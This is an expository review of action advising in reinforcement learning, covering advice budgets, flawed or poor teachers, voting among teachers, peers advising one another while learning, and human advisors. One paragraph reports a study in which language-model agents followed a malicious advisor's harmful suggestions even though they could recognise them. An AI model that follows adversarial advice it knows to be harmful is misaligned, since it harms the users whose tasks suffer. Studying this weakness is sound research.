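The weaker teacher still helped the stronger student, but only through mistake correcting and predictive advising. Students advised in these ways went on to outscore their teacher. With early or importance advising, the student did no better than without advice, although importance advising had helped the same kind of student when the teacher also had 7 features. The best teachers in this pairing spent their advice quickly, before the student overtook them, whereas 7-feature teachers had done better by spreading it out.

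When the stronger teacher advised the weaker student, every advising rule helped, but the teacher predicted the student's actions correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 86% in the opposite pairing. In a corridor with two possible moves, guessing would be right half the time. The teacher's classifier uses the teacher's own features, which may leave out what the student is reacting to. The prediction errors made predictive advising slightly worse than importance advising.

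Differences in learning algorithm mattered less. Q-learning teachers could advise Sarsa students and vice versa, although the two algorithms' policies scored about 200 points apart. Sarsa students gained more from advice, whichever algorithm the teacher had used. In Mountain Car, teachers were just as effective when they divided positions and speeds into a different grid from the student's. None of these teachers did harm, but all played as well as their features allowed, so these experiments tested differences between teacher and student more than bad teaching.

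### A poor teacher in StarCraft

Taylor and colleagues tested a teacher that hadn't mastered its task. Their "poor" StarCraft teacher had trained for 200 episodes instead of 500 and averaged a reward of −10.7, compared with 16.2 for the good teacher. Both had an advice budget of 50.

The game's rewards make a bad strategy attractive. The Marine loses 0.3 points for every action, so it loses 300 points if it wanders around for the full 1,000 actions. Walking up to the Zergling and dying ends the episode at about −15, while shooting it safely from behind the barrier earns about 20. Students of the poor teacher learned to die quickly, which scores far better than wandering but made the winning strategy much harder to find. Once a student has learned to die quickly, it scores lower whenever it tries something slower, unless it happens to win.

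The area under the learning curve only partly reflects this failure. Improving from −300 to −15 adds 285 points per episode, while improving from −15 to 20 adds only 35, so a student that never learns to win can still get most of the available improvement. This may be why the advising rules ranked in nearly the same order as with the good teacher, with mistake correcting still ahead.

Alternating advice was the exception and did significantly worse with the poor teacher. Taylor and colleagues suggested that a poor teacher needs a criterion for choosing when to advise, such as importance, but early advising has no such criterion and still did well. Another possible explanation is that 50 consecutive actions from a poor teacher form a coherent attempt, while isolated ones don't, but nobody tested this.

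Their explanation of the students' scores is also incomplete. They wrote that students eventually outscored the poor teacher because they had learned to die quickly. But a quick death earns about −15, which is lower than the teacher's −10.7, so some students probably wounded or killed the Zergling at least some of the time.

### Why the best player may not be the best teacher

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas questioned whether the agent with the highest score makes the best teacher, because the best move for an expert, such as chasing an edible ghost, may be a poor one for a student. Suppose a risky action is worth 400 points if the player follows it up well and −200 otherwise, while a safer action is worth 250 with good follow-up and 150 without. An expert that always follows up well will recommend the risky action. For a student that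 follows up well a quarter of the time, the risky action is worth −50 on average and the safer one 175.

In one experiment, five Pac-Man teachers trained using Q-learning with different discount factors. A sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and values actions by how far their rewards exceed the long-run average. Each teacher then advised students with five different discount factors, giving one piece of advice every four steps up to a total of 1,000. The R-learning teacher scored lowest of the six when playing alone, with 2,493 points, but it improved every kind of student and taught almost as well as the best teacher.

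The teachers' scores suggested a better guide than the average, the coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation of an agent's scores divided by their mean:

c = σ / μ

The Q-learning teacher with a discount factor of 0.9 averaged 3,634 points with a standard deviation of 1,190, so its coefficient of variation was 1,190 / 3,634 = 0.33. The one with a discount factor of 0.999 averaged 2,608 points with a standard deviation of 730, for a coefficient of 0.28. The R-learning teacher's coefficient was also 0.28. The 0.999 teacher scored about 1,000 points less than the 0.9 teacher but gave more helpful advice, plausibly because policies with steady scores rely less on risky sequences that a student can't complete.

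The evidence for this measure is fairly weak. In a follow-up, Fachantidis and colleagues trained 30 Q-learning teachers with identical settings, but the teachers ended up with different policies. The correlation between a teacher's coefficient of variation and its student's score was −0.3, which they reported as significant. The correlation between the teacher's own average score and its student's score was 0.3, which narrowly missed significance. The two correlations are equally strong, and with 30 teachers a correlation of that size is on the borderline of significance. The follow-up therefore supports considering a teacher's steadiness in addition to its average score, but not replacing the average with it.

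A high-scoring agent can also be a poor teacher because it knows only one way to do the task. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that could finish wiping a table by a shorter or a longer route. One agent had specialized in the shorter route and earned the most reward, but it had never visited many of the states on the longer route. Another had practiced both routes about equally and earned less. Students advised by the specialist did only slightly better than students without advice, while those advised by the agent that knew both routes learned faster and collected more reward. The researchers recommended choosing the teacher whose visits are spread most evenly over the states. But they compared only one agent of each type, so other differences between the two may have contributed to the result.

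### Combining several teachers

A student with several teachers can let them vote. In *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016), the student asks every teacher for an action the first time it meets a state and stores the most popular answer. It then alternates between this combined policy and its own, and the teachers' share of control, β, shrinks each round.

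Voting helps if most teachers are right and make different mistakes. Suppose a state has two actions and three teachers are each right 80% of the time, independently. The majority is then right 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than following one teacher. Voting also requires more advice, since each teacher needs a budget of one answer per state. Ten teachers in an 11 × 11 grid could give up to 1,210 pieces of advice.

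To describe how much a bad teacher hurts, Zhan and colleagues used regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible one. Let ρ be the teachers' regret divided by the regret of the student's own learning method. Their upper limit on the student's regret is the limit for learning alone multiplied by

1 − β + ρβ

With β = 0.5, a teacher with a fifth of the student's regret (ρ = 0.2) reduces the limit to 60%, and one with twice the regret (ρ = 2) raises it to 150%. A teacher does harm when ρ is above 1, meaning its advice is worse than what the student would do anyway, even if that advice isn't bad in absolute terms. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from a simple environment without threats, where the seemingly harmless rule of going up whenever on a ladder made learning worse.

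The formula is not very informative about Zhan and colleagues' experiments, because β is the teachers' smallest share in any round. That share fell to about 0.001 in the experiments, which makes the factor almost exactly 1 for any ordinary teacher.

The experiments used ten teachers in three tasks, including a maze where the agent has to move blocks out of its way. Students with optimal teachers matched the best policy. Students whose teachers advised random actions or the worst actions learned more slowly than students without advice, but still reached optimal behavior. A rival method that could only choose among the teachers' policies learned nothing from very poor teachers. So reducing the teachers' control over time is what protected students from bad advice. All the teachers in a group were of the same kind, so the experiments didn't test whether good teachers can outvote a few bad ones.

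### Letting the student choose a teacher

Asking one well-chosen teacher takes fewer queries than asking ten, but the student needs a sensible way to choose. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) gave students five teachers trained to reach the same corner of a 10 × 10 grid under different rewards.

| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
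| High reward | 100 | −0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | −0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | −0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | −1 |
| Conservative | 5 | −0.05 |

The student consulted the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Over 1,250 runs, it chose the conservative teacher 93% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.5%. Mesto and Cruz interpreted this as a preference for safe, consistent advice. They reasoned that students fail often at first, so the teachers with small step penalties lose the least and stay ahead.

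The table doesn't support this explanation well. After 100 steps without reaching the goal, the conservative teacher's total would be −5 and the low-penalty teacher's would be −1. The low-penalty teacher would also earn more at the goal, so it should have won under this rule. The conservative teacher's rewards are also exactly half the balanced teacher's, and halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Unless their penalties for running out of time differed, their rewards would not lead these two teachers to give different advice about risk. The result is better evidence that a running total is a poor way to compare teachers with different reward functions. A student could avoid the problem by comparing its own reward after following each teacher.

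Another experiment by Mesto and Cruz tested how accurate advice has to be. The goal moved every ten episodes, and the student consulted a teacher trained for the current goal. The experiment set separate probabilities for the teacher being available and for its advice being correct. When the teacher was wrong, it recommended the action with its lowest Q-value.

Students without teachers averaged a reward of −15.8. They averaged 9.2 with a teacher that was always available and right. When the probability of the teacher being available and the probability of its advice being right were both 0.6, they averaged 0.5, and when both were 0.2, they did about as badly as without a teacher. Mesto and Cruz concluded that both probabilities need to be at least 0.6, but the next lower value they tested was 0.4, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. It would probably be lower for a teacher that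 makes ordinary mistakes, since a random wrong action is often less harmful than the worst one.

### Following advice less often

The simplest protection against bad advice is to follow only some of it. In the table-wiping task, a wrong action often ended the attempt with a large penalty. Cruz and colleagues found that advice that was right 75% or 80% of the time gave students little or no advantage over learning alone, while advice that was right 95% of the time was nearly as good as perfect advice. Students that followed only a quarter of the advice coped better with an unreliable teacher, and they still learned much faster than unadvised students when the teacher was always right.

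If the budget counts every answer, though, a student that ignores three quarters of them uses up four answers for each one it follows. The student could avoid this waste by deciding whether to obey before it asks, but then it couldn't base that decision on what the advice says.

Fading out the advice over time works in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write a program that advises a student on a task: unlock a door with a key, put the key down and fetch a box. They then deliberately replaced the program's advice for one or two of the task's eight skills, such as picking up the key, with random actions. At each step the student followed the program with probability ε/2, acted randomly with probability ε/2, and otherwise used its own policy. ε fell during training.

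The damaged advice still made learning faster than no advice. Some of the gain came from before training, when the student used recorded behavior to learn which states were promising. To avoid copying the program's mistakes, the student gave every action in a state the same starting Q-value. The program's advice also didn't count against a budget, so these results don't show how well fading works under one.

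### Checking advice before following it

A student can also judge each piece of advice against what it already knows. Shihab and colleagues treated buying advice and following it as separate decisions. For each action, their student keeps a lower estimate L and an upper estimate U of its value. Once it has paid for an answer, it follows the advised action a only if

L(s, a) ≥ max U(s, a′) − ε

where the maximum is over all actions a′ and ε is the loss it will tolerate. The advised action must also look at least as good on average as the student's own choice. Suppose the student thinks the advised action is worth between 6 and 8 and the alternative between 3 and 9. Following the advice could then cost it up to 3 points, so it accepts the advice at ε = 3 and rejects it at ε = 2. Early in training these ranges are wide, so the student tends to reject good advice just when it has the most to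 learn.

When Shihab and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the advice, a student that checked each answer before following it accepted about 65% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 100 requests would give it about 33 correct actions and 24 wrong ones to follow. The check raises the share of correct actions from 50% to 58%, but the student needs about three requests to get each correct action instead of two, because rejected answers still count against the budget. With half the advice corrupted, students earned slightly more reward with the check switched off. The check reduced the number of harmful actions, but no setting of ε clearly improved the reward.

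A student that can recognize bad advice may still follow it. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested language-model agents with a malicious advisor. On average, the models assigned negative values to harmful suggestions and positive values to helpful ones, so they could tell them apart. Malicious advice still reduced their performance. The largest drop was 75% from the baseline, for Claude Opus 4.8 on web navigation, while the same model's performance fell by only 10% when merging code.

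A student could test the teacher by asking for advice in states where the student already knows the best action, instead of checking every answer. Suppose it asks ten such questions and keeps the teacher if at most one answer is wrong. It would have a 91% chance of keeping a teacher that is right 95% of the time, and a 24% chance of keeping one that is right 75% of the time. The student would learn nothing about the task from the test, and a specialist like the one in the table-wiping experiment could pass and still give bad advice elsewhere. Ten questions would use 1% of the budget in Pac-Man but 20% in StarCraft.

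## Can agents that are all still learning advise one another?

Most of the flawed teachers discussed so far had fixed policies. When a team of agents starts learning a task together, none of them has mastered it and all their policies keep changing. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) argued that such agents can still teach one another because they don't all know the same things. One agent may have explored a region that is new to its teammate, joined the team earlier, or used a better learning algorithm.

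Every agent can now be both student and teacher, so it has to judge when it knows too little and when it knows enough to help. Each agent has an asking budget, which limits how many times it can receive advice, and a giving budget, which limits how many times it can provide it. An unanswered request uses neither budget. If two teammates answer the same request, the student's asking budget and each teammate's giving budget all fall by one.

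When every agent has the same budgets for asking and giving advice, some budgets can run out before others. Suppose a team has one experienced agent and two beginners, and each can ask for 1,000 pieces of advice and give 1,000. The beginners can ask for 2,000 pieces in total, but the experienced agent can give only 1,000. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead uses one budget for both asking and giving, because a device such as a wireless sensor has a single battery for all its messages. However, an agent that answers many early requests may have no budget left to ask for advice itself.

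### Deciding whether to ask and whether to answer

In da Silva, Glatt and Costa's method, each step runs as follows.

1. The student calculates a probability of asking, P_ask. With that probability, it broadcasts a request to its teammates.
2. Each teammate with some giving budget left calculates a probability of answering, P_give. With that probability, it names the action its own policy would take in the student's state.
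3. The student takes the most frequently suggested action. If it gets no answer, it acts on its own.

The probability of asking depends on n(s), the number of times the student has visited the state:

P_ask(s) = (1 + υ_a)^(−√n(s))

The setting υ_a controls how quickly the student stops asking. The probability of answering is

P_give(s) = 1 − (1 + υ_g)^(−Ψ(s))

where Ψ(s) is the teammate's confidence and υ_g is a second setting. The visit-based version sets Ψ(s) to log₂ n(s), using the teammate's own visit count. The value-based version also takes account of the state's importance:

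Ψ(s) = √n(s) · [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)]

Suppose a student has visited a state four times and υ_a is 0.5, as in the experiments. It asks for advice with probability 1.5^(−2), or 44.4%. Teammate A has visited the state 16 times, and its Q-values there have a range of 0.5. In the value-based version, where υ_g was 1.5, its confidence is √16 × 0.5 = 2, so it answers with probability 1 − 2.5^(−2), or 84%. Teammate B has visited 100 times, but its Q-values have a range of 0.1, so its confidence is √100 × 0.1 = 1 and it answers with probability 60%. The chance that at least one of them answers is 93.6%, so the student has a 41.6% chance of following advice on this visit. After 100 visits, the student's chance of asking would be under 2%.

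The example shows some weaknesses of the method. Teammate A is more likely to answer than B despite having much less experience. Neither has access to the student's visit count for the state, so a teammate may advise a student with more experience than its own. In a team of three, the student gets at most two answers, which either agree or tie, so the vote can't overrule a mistaken teammate. The value-based formula also depends on the size of the rewards. With the range of 100 that can occur in Pac-Man, a teammate would almost certainly answer after a single visit.

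### Results in simulated football

The test used Half Field Offense, the football game from the experiments on reusing advice. Three learning players tried to score against a goalkeeper that used the policy of Helios, the 2012 RoboCup 2D champions. A player with the ball could shoot, dribble, or pass to its nearer or farther teammate. Da Silva and colleagues set each budget at 1,000, about the number of steps in ten successful episodes, and trained the players for 5,000 episodes. Every 20 episodes, the players played 100 test games with advice and learning turned off. The table compares the percentage of test games in which they scored, averaged over 50 runs, with the percentage for players that learned without advice.

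| Method | Compared with no advice | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based version | Better from about episode 1,400 to the end | Less than 40% |
| Visit-based version | Better from 1,400 to 1,900 and after 4,000 | Not all of it |
| Importance advising | Worse from about 100 to 750, then no different | All, by about episode 750 |
| Sharing records of successful episodes | Better from 600 to 800, then no different | All, by episode 80 |

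Importance advising failed because a half-trained player's Q-values can be far apart by chance, which makes an ordinary state look important. The value-based version multiplies the same range of Q-values by a measure of experience, and this change was enough to make the rule helpful.

*An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports that the visit-based version improved final performance only modestly, by roughly 6%. In the later experiments on advice reuse, players that followed each piece of advice once also showed only a small gain.

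### Novelty in place of visit counts

For teams of deep-learning agents, *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaces visit counts with novelty, measured by random network distillation. An agent asks for advice if its novelty score for the current state is above 10. A teammate can answer if its own score for that state is below 3, so an agent with a score between 3 and 10 neither asks nor answers. In the early advising version, teammates answer every request they qualify to answer. In the importance advising version, they answer only if the range of their Q-values is also above 1.

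Three agents had to cover three landmarks on a 10 × 10 grid as quickly as possible. The method was designed for agents that learn at the same time, but neither team tested consisted entirely of beginners. One team had an untrained agent, one trained for 10,000 episodes and one trained for 20,000. In the other, all three agents had trained for 10,000 episodes, but with different starting areas for agents and landmarks. The budgets for asking for and giving advice ranged from 1,000 to unlimited, and each result is an average of ten runs.

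There is no good evidence that advice helped the team with mixed experience. Ilhan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of rule and budget against a team that received no advice, at four points in training and on two measures. Only one of these 96 comparisons was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about five if the comparisons were independent.

The team of specialists did better. With early advising and a budget of 5,000, the area under its learning curve rose from 105.5 to 112.7, and its final score rose from 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect play. Budgets of 10,000 and above gave identical results because the agents stopped asking for advice before reaching the limit. Importance advising raised the area by at most 2%, which wasn't significant. These results fit the idea that agents help one another most when they have explored different parts of a task. They also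 suggest that the range of Q-values is a poor guide to importance when each agent learned its values under different conditions.

### Learning to advise a teammate

In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) replaced the hand-made rules with learned ones. Earlier researchers had trained a single teacher to decide when to advise. In their method, each of two teammates learns the task and also learns when to ask, when to answer and what to recommend. The teacher sees the student's state and both agents' Q-values for that state. It can recommend any action, including one it wouldn't take itself, or give no advice.

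Training alternates between two phases. In the first, both agents learn the task from scratch, using their current rules for asking and advising. In the second, a central program improves those rules, using the teammate's learning progress after each piece of advice as the reward. The agents then start learning the task again with the improved rules.

The teacher's reward strongly affects how well the student learns. When Omidshafiei and colleagues rewarded teachers with the task reward, the teachers learned always to recommend the best action. The pair scored well while the advice lasted, but the students did badly alone because they had not been encouraged to explore. Of the six measures of learning progress they tried, the most reliable gave the teacher a reward of 1 when the student's own estimate of future reward was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. This measure is indirect, since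 a student can overestimate its future reward.

The table shows final scores in three small tasks. In the repeated game, the agents have to find a good combination of actions over five rounds. In Hallway and Room, they have to reach opposite goals.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Da Silva and colleagues, visit-based | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
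| Da Silva and colleagues, value-based | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Importance advising by expert teammates | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Learned advising | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Da Silva, Glatt and Costa's rules brought no clear benefit here. Their scores varied so much between runs that the small differences from the scores without advice mean little. Learned advising did best in all three tasks. In Room, it also raised the area under the learning curve from 22 to 79.

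Omidshafiei and colleagues' method has no fixed budget, but it can subtract a communication cost from the advising reward for each piece of advice. In the Hallway task, both agents advised each other without this cost, but at a cost of 0.5, one agent did most of the advising. The cost discourages advice of little value but doesn't cap the total, since an agent can always give more if the expected benefit is high enough.

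The advising rules also took about four to six rounds to train, and the agents had to learn the task from scratch in each round. The training could still be worthwhile if the rules work on later tasks. In one test, rules trained on one version of Room raised the area under the learning curve from 24 to 68 on a mirrored version. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested only pairs of agents and left larger teams for future work.

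### Sharing Q-values instead of actions

Advice can become outdated when the whole team is learning. For example, passing to the left is good advice only while a teammate tends to run there. *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint* (Zhu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) adds that a student may have to follow even good advice many times to learn its value, while teammates' behavior keeps changing the outcome.

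They illustrated this with a game in which two predators chase a prey. In one state, a predator received advice seven times to go up, as its Q-value for that action gradually rose. When its teammate sent the Q-value instead, one message made going up the highest-valued action.

In their partaker-sharer framework, the partaker is the student and the sharer is the teacher. A sharing step works like this.

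1. The student decides whether to ask by using da Silva, Glatt and Costa's formula. Its request includes the number of times it has updated each Q-value in the current state.
2. Each teammate finds the action a\* with its own highest Q-value there. It shares that Q-value only if m_teacher · ξ > m_student, where the m's are the two agents' update counts for a\*.
3. The student replaces its own Q-value for a\* with the shared one and takes the action that now has the highest value.

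The factor ξ equals R / (R + 1), where R is the range of the teacher's Q-values. If R is 0.25, ξ is 0.2, so 40 updates by the teacher count as 8. The teacher will then share its value with a student that has made 5 updates, but not with one that has made 10. When the choice of action seems more important, R is larger and ξ rises, so the teacher needs less of a lead in experience.

Zhu and colleagues tested the framework in three tasks, each with an unlimited budget and two limited ones. In football, the limited budgets for asking and giving were 150 and 50, far below the 1,000 in the 2017 experiment. Players scored at a higher rate with the framework than with action advice at every budget. Even with no limit, each player shared only about 125 Q-values in 10,000 episodes. In a chase with four predators, the framework again beat action advice at every budget, and each predator needed to share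 about 2,000 values.

Sharing Q-values works only if the agents learn comparable Q-values from the same rewards, and the tested version stores them in a table. Action advice, by contrast, can pass between agents that use completely different learning methods. The budgets also count one Q-value the same as one action, although the framework's requests carry more information.

### When learners pass on their mistakes

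The clearest evidence that learners can harm one another comes from Zhu and colleagues' third task, Spread, in which two agents must cover two landmarks on a 6 × 6 grid. They tested action advice, their own framework, and a version that shares Q-values but uses da Silva, Glatt and Costa's rules for when to ask and answer. The table compares each method with a baseline in which the agents don't communicate.

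| Asking and giving budgets | Action advice | Q-values, older timing rules | Partaker-sharer framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Better | Much better | Best |
| 3,000 each | About the same | Slightly better | Best |
| 1,500 each | Significantly worse | Significantly worse | Best |

In this task, a small amount of advice was worse than none, while unlimited advice helped. Under the older rules, agents ask most often in states they hardly know, which at the start means almost every state. A small budget therefore runs out while the teachers are still beginners, and the agents get no better advice later to correct the teachers' mistakes.

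The framework avoided the harm by sharing Q-values and also requiring the teacher to have more experience than the student. Sharing Q-values alone wasn't enough. The same requirement might also have helped with action advice, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that.

A rule that works for expert teachers can hurt performance when the teachers are still learning, as the 2017 football experiments show. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the experiments with students that announced their intended actions, so teachers could save their advice for apparent mistakes. Their own methods performed as well as before with less advice. With importance advising, the budget lasted longer, but after about episode 2,700 the players did significantly worse than with ordinary importance advising, and their final performance was also lower. A beginner that corrects every action it disagrees with will sometimes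 replace a good action with a bad one, and it can do so for longer when the budget lasts longer.

With one trained player added to the team, importance advising still did worse than no advice between about episodes 120 and 650 because the two learners kept giving misleading advice. The value-based version was never significantly worse than no advice and was better after about episode 1,300.

Experience is an imperfect safeguard because an experienced agent can still be wrong. The StarCraft students that learned to die quickly would have visited the states along that route many times, so all of these methods would have rated them as well qualified to recommend it. Zhan and Taylor's proof that a finite amount of bad advice does no permanent harm doesn't resolve this problem, because it assumes that the task's rules stay fixed, whereas each learner's environment includes teammates whose behavior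 keeps changing.

### Sharing among learners in 2025 and 2026

An experienced teammate can still give unsuitable advice if it sees a different part of the game. *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to summarize each agent's view so that teammates' summaries agree as closely as possible. A student gives more weight to teammates whose summaries are close to its own. The student doesn't have to follow their advice, but if it picks one of the actions they rate lowest, it draws again. It also receives a small bonus for actions they rate highly and a penalty for those they rate poorly.

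In StarCraft II battles and simulated football, averaged over five runs, this method did better than da Silva, Glatt and Costa's value-based version. Zu and colleagues blamed the older method's results on too much imitation of the teacher, but they didn't measure imitation directly. Their own method had a similar problem: when they increased the number of low-rated actions that trigger a second draw, the agents learned faster at first but finished with lower scores. Their method has no fixed advice budget, so the comparison doesn't show which is better when messages are scarce.

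*Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has agents share recorded experience instead of advice. The program chooses one agent as the source, for example the one with the lowest average uncertainty. Each of the other agents selects records from it, such as those where the source was much more confident than the receiver. A record includes the reward that followed the action, so the receiver doesn't have to rely on the source's judgment. Across four tasks, the method matched or outperformed the action-advising methods tested, with larger gains in the more complex tasks. However, its budget limits the number of records an agent takes in each transfer, not the total over training.

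Language-model agents that work in parallel face a similar choice between exploring alone and consulting their peers. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), an agent learns when to ask for help, and the system searches its peers' records for the one most likely to have the answer. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) limited how many queries each agent could make on its own and let the agents decide whether to use a shared message board. When all the tasks were shared, 46% of agents running the model Sol read their peers' messages at a limit of 4 queries each, 80% at a limit of 16, and 46% at a limit of 32. At the 32-query limit, some agents expressed confidence in their own queries and went ahead without posting.

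*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) tested whether such agents must explore for themselves before they have anything useful to share. In the game LP85, a team of five communicating agents solved the final level in 65% of trials. Even the best of five agents working separately never got that far, and a single agent with five times the usual number of actions did little better. But when each team member had only a fifth of the usual number of actions, the team solved nothing beyond the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same total number of actions.

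## What happens when the advisors are people?

Researchers often justify an advice budget on the grounds that people have limited time and patience, but the teachers in the main budget experiments, from Torrey and Taylor onwards, were programs. A program answers at once, doesn't get tired and can look at every state of every game.

Only a few studies have had people suggest actions to a reinforcement-learning student. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared people who suggested actions with people who rated them. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had people guide a student by voice. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who misunderstood part of a task. None of these three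 studies limited the number of suggestions. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, enforced a limit, but their only human advisor was one of the two authors, who rated states before training instead of suggesting actions during it.

| Study | People advising | Task | Form of advice | What limited the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
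| Bignold and colleagues | 10, plus 10 who gave ratings | Mountain Car | Pressing a key for left or right | The person chose when to stop |
| Krening | 24 | Rescuing someone in a small game world | Speaking a direction | The person chose when to stop |
| Scherf and colleagues | 28 | Sorting objects with a robot | Choosing an action on a tablet | A set number of rounds |
| Dagenais and David | 1 | Crossing a frozen lake | Rating tiles in advance | 10% or 5% of tiles |

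### Half a second to answer

Bignold and colleagues recruited 20 people at a university who had no experience with machine learning. Each person had a five-minute introduction that explained the best way to get the car up the hill, and then supervised one episode. At every step they had half a second to press one of two keys. If they pressed neither, the student chose its own action. They could stop when they thought it had learned the task or when they got tired of advising.

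The people who suggested actions helped on more than twice as many steps as those who gave ratings, and they were right nearly twice as often. The difference in accuracy is very clear, and the difference in steps is significant at p = 0.037. The paper also counts some weaker differences as significant, but only by replacing the usual threshold of p = 0.05 with 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of those results.

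Delay may explain much of the difference in accuracy between suggesting actions and rating them. In Mountain Car, the best push stays the same until the car turns around, so a suggestion that arrives one step late is usually still right, whereas a late rating is applied to the wrong action. The people who suggested actions made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. In Pac-Man, "go left" could be useless or dangerous half a second later, so people might be much less accurate there.

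People also advised more often in states the car reaches only after learning to build up speed. Advice is easier to give at that stage, but the student probably needs it less.

It is unclear how much advice people gave. The paper reports an average of 9.15 advised steps per person across both groups, but the simulated advisor in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, whose figures probably come from this trial, was available on 47% of steps. At that rate, a person would give about 50 suggestions in a single good episode. The trial also doesn't show how much faster the students learned, because measuring their performance wasn't its main purpose.

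### Spoken advice and frustration

Krening recruited 24 people without expertise in machine learning, including a piano teacher and a lawyer. They trained two students to find an injured person in a game world and bring him to the exit while avoiding radiation. One student took the spoken directions "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the other learned from spoken praise and criticism.

The student that took directions followed each one for several steps. It also stored the direction and followed it again whenever it returned to the same states, unless the person gave a new one. Krening suggested making each piece of advice last between two and eight seconds. At two steps per second, for example, a direction that lasts five seconds covers 10 steps.

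People found this student less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. It also took less time to train and earned more reward, although people gave both students about the same amount of input. Krening's human experiment had no student that learned alone, so it doesn't show how much either kind of teaching improved on ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some methods protect a student by having it follow only part of the advice, as in Cruz and colleagues' table-wiping experiments. Krening found that people became more frustrated with such a student because it seemed to ignore them, and a real teacher might give up.

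People may also want something that the reward doesn't measure. In Krening's game, the shortest route passes beside the radiation and earns 102 points, while a route that stays farther away earns 100. Someone who recommends the second route may understand the task well, but a reward-based measure of accuracy would count some of their advice as wrong.

### Errors in particular states

Scherf and colleagues asked people to help a robot put objects into the right boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which the robot could measure only by lifting it. In the first two experiments, the objects and box labels were blue or orange, and the researchers didn't tell people that weight mattered. As intended, this led many people to sort by color. Their advice on choosing a box was wrong more often than their advice on reaching and grasping objects.

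Overall accuracy doesn't show this pattern. Suppose sorting an object takes four actions: going to the object, grasping it, going to a box and dropping the object in. A person who always suggests the wrong box is right 75% of the time, but every object ends up in the wrong place. If the same number of errors occurred at random, all four suggestions would be right for about 32% of objects.

Slow answers can reveal some of these errors. In a third experiment, participants knew that the robot was sorting by weight but not what counted as light, medium or heavy. They took a median of 1.17 seconds to choose a box for a familiar object and 2.56 seconds for an unfamiliar one. But in the first experiment, where nobody told participants whether they had sorted correctly, they often chose the wrong box without hesitating. They chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (1.60 seconds compared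 with 1.81).

Facial movements were less useful. The researchers excluded seven people with beards because the software couldn't read their faces well enough, and the measurements from the others didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

Scherf and colleagues' algorithm, LUNAA, keeps a separate measure of trust for each state. It gives three scores between 0 and 1 to the advised action and uses the lowest:

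- The first score measures consistency. If a person has given the same advice n times out of the last N in that state, the score is (n/N − 0.5)/0.5, or zero if that is negative. Eight times out of ten gives 0.6.
- The second compares the best total reward the student has earned after taking that advice with the best totals for other advice.
- The third measures how certain the person seemed, using response time and facial movements.

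The researchers recorded people's advice in the first two experiments and replayed it to new students for eight episodes. LUNAA students used only the first two scores and learned significantly faster than students without advice. They also learned faster than students that gradually reduced their trust in all advice at the same rate.

This worked less well when a teacher repeated the same mistake. In a grid world with simulated advice, a teacher that always gave the same wrong answer in one state made these students slower than students without advice. Adding the third score solved the problem, but the simulation assumed that 95% of the time, a teacher's behavior correctly signals whether the advice is right. The people who confidently sorted by color show that this assumption can be far too optimistic.

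*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents a method that can keep, reverse or discard a person's ratings, depending on the rewards that follow. Reversing is less useful for action advice because, with more than two actions, knowing that one is wrong doesn't identify the right one.

### How people adapt to the student

In *Sophie's Kitchen*, a game built for research on teaching, people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal told 18 players that they could reward or punish the robot but not tell it what to do. Players could also attach a reward to a particular object.

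Many used these rewards to steer the robot anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The learning program treated the hint as a reward for what the robot had just done. Action advice lets people steer the robot directly.

Players also rewarded the robot more often as training went on. Thomaz and colleagues thought this was because the players saw that their feedback was working. But reinforcement learning usually benefits more from early feedback, so people who follow this pattern under a budget could save too much of their budget for later. Not all teachers follow this pattern. In experiments with a real robot, Suay (2016) had an experienced teacher narrow down the robot's possible actions by pointing out which object to use. This shortened training, especially in the larger version of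 the task, and the teacher was able to reduce the number of interactions sooner.

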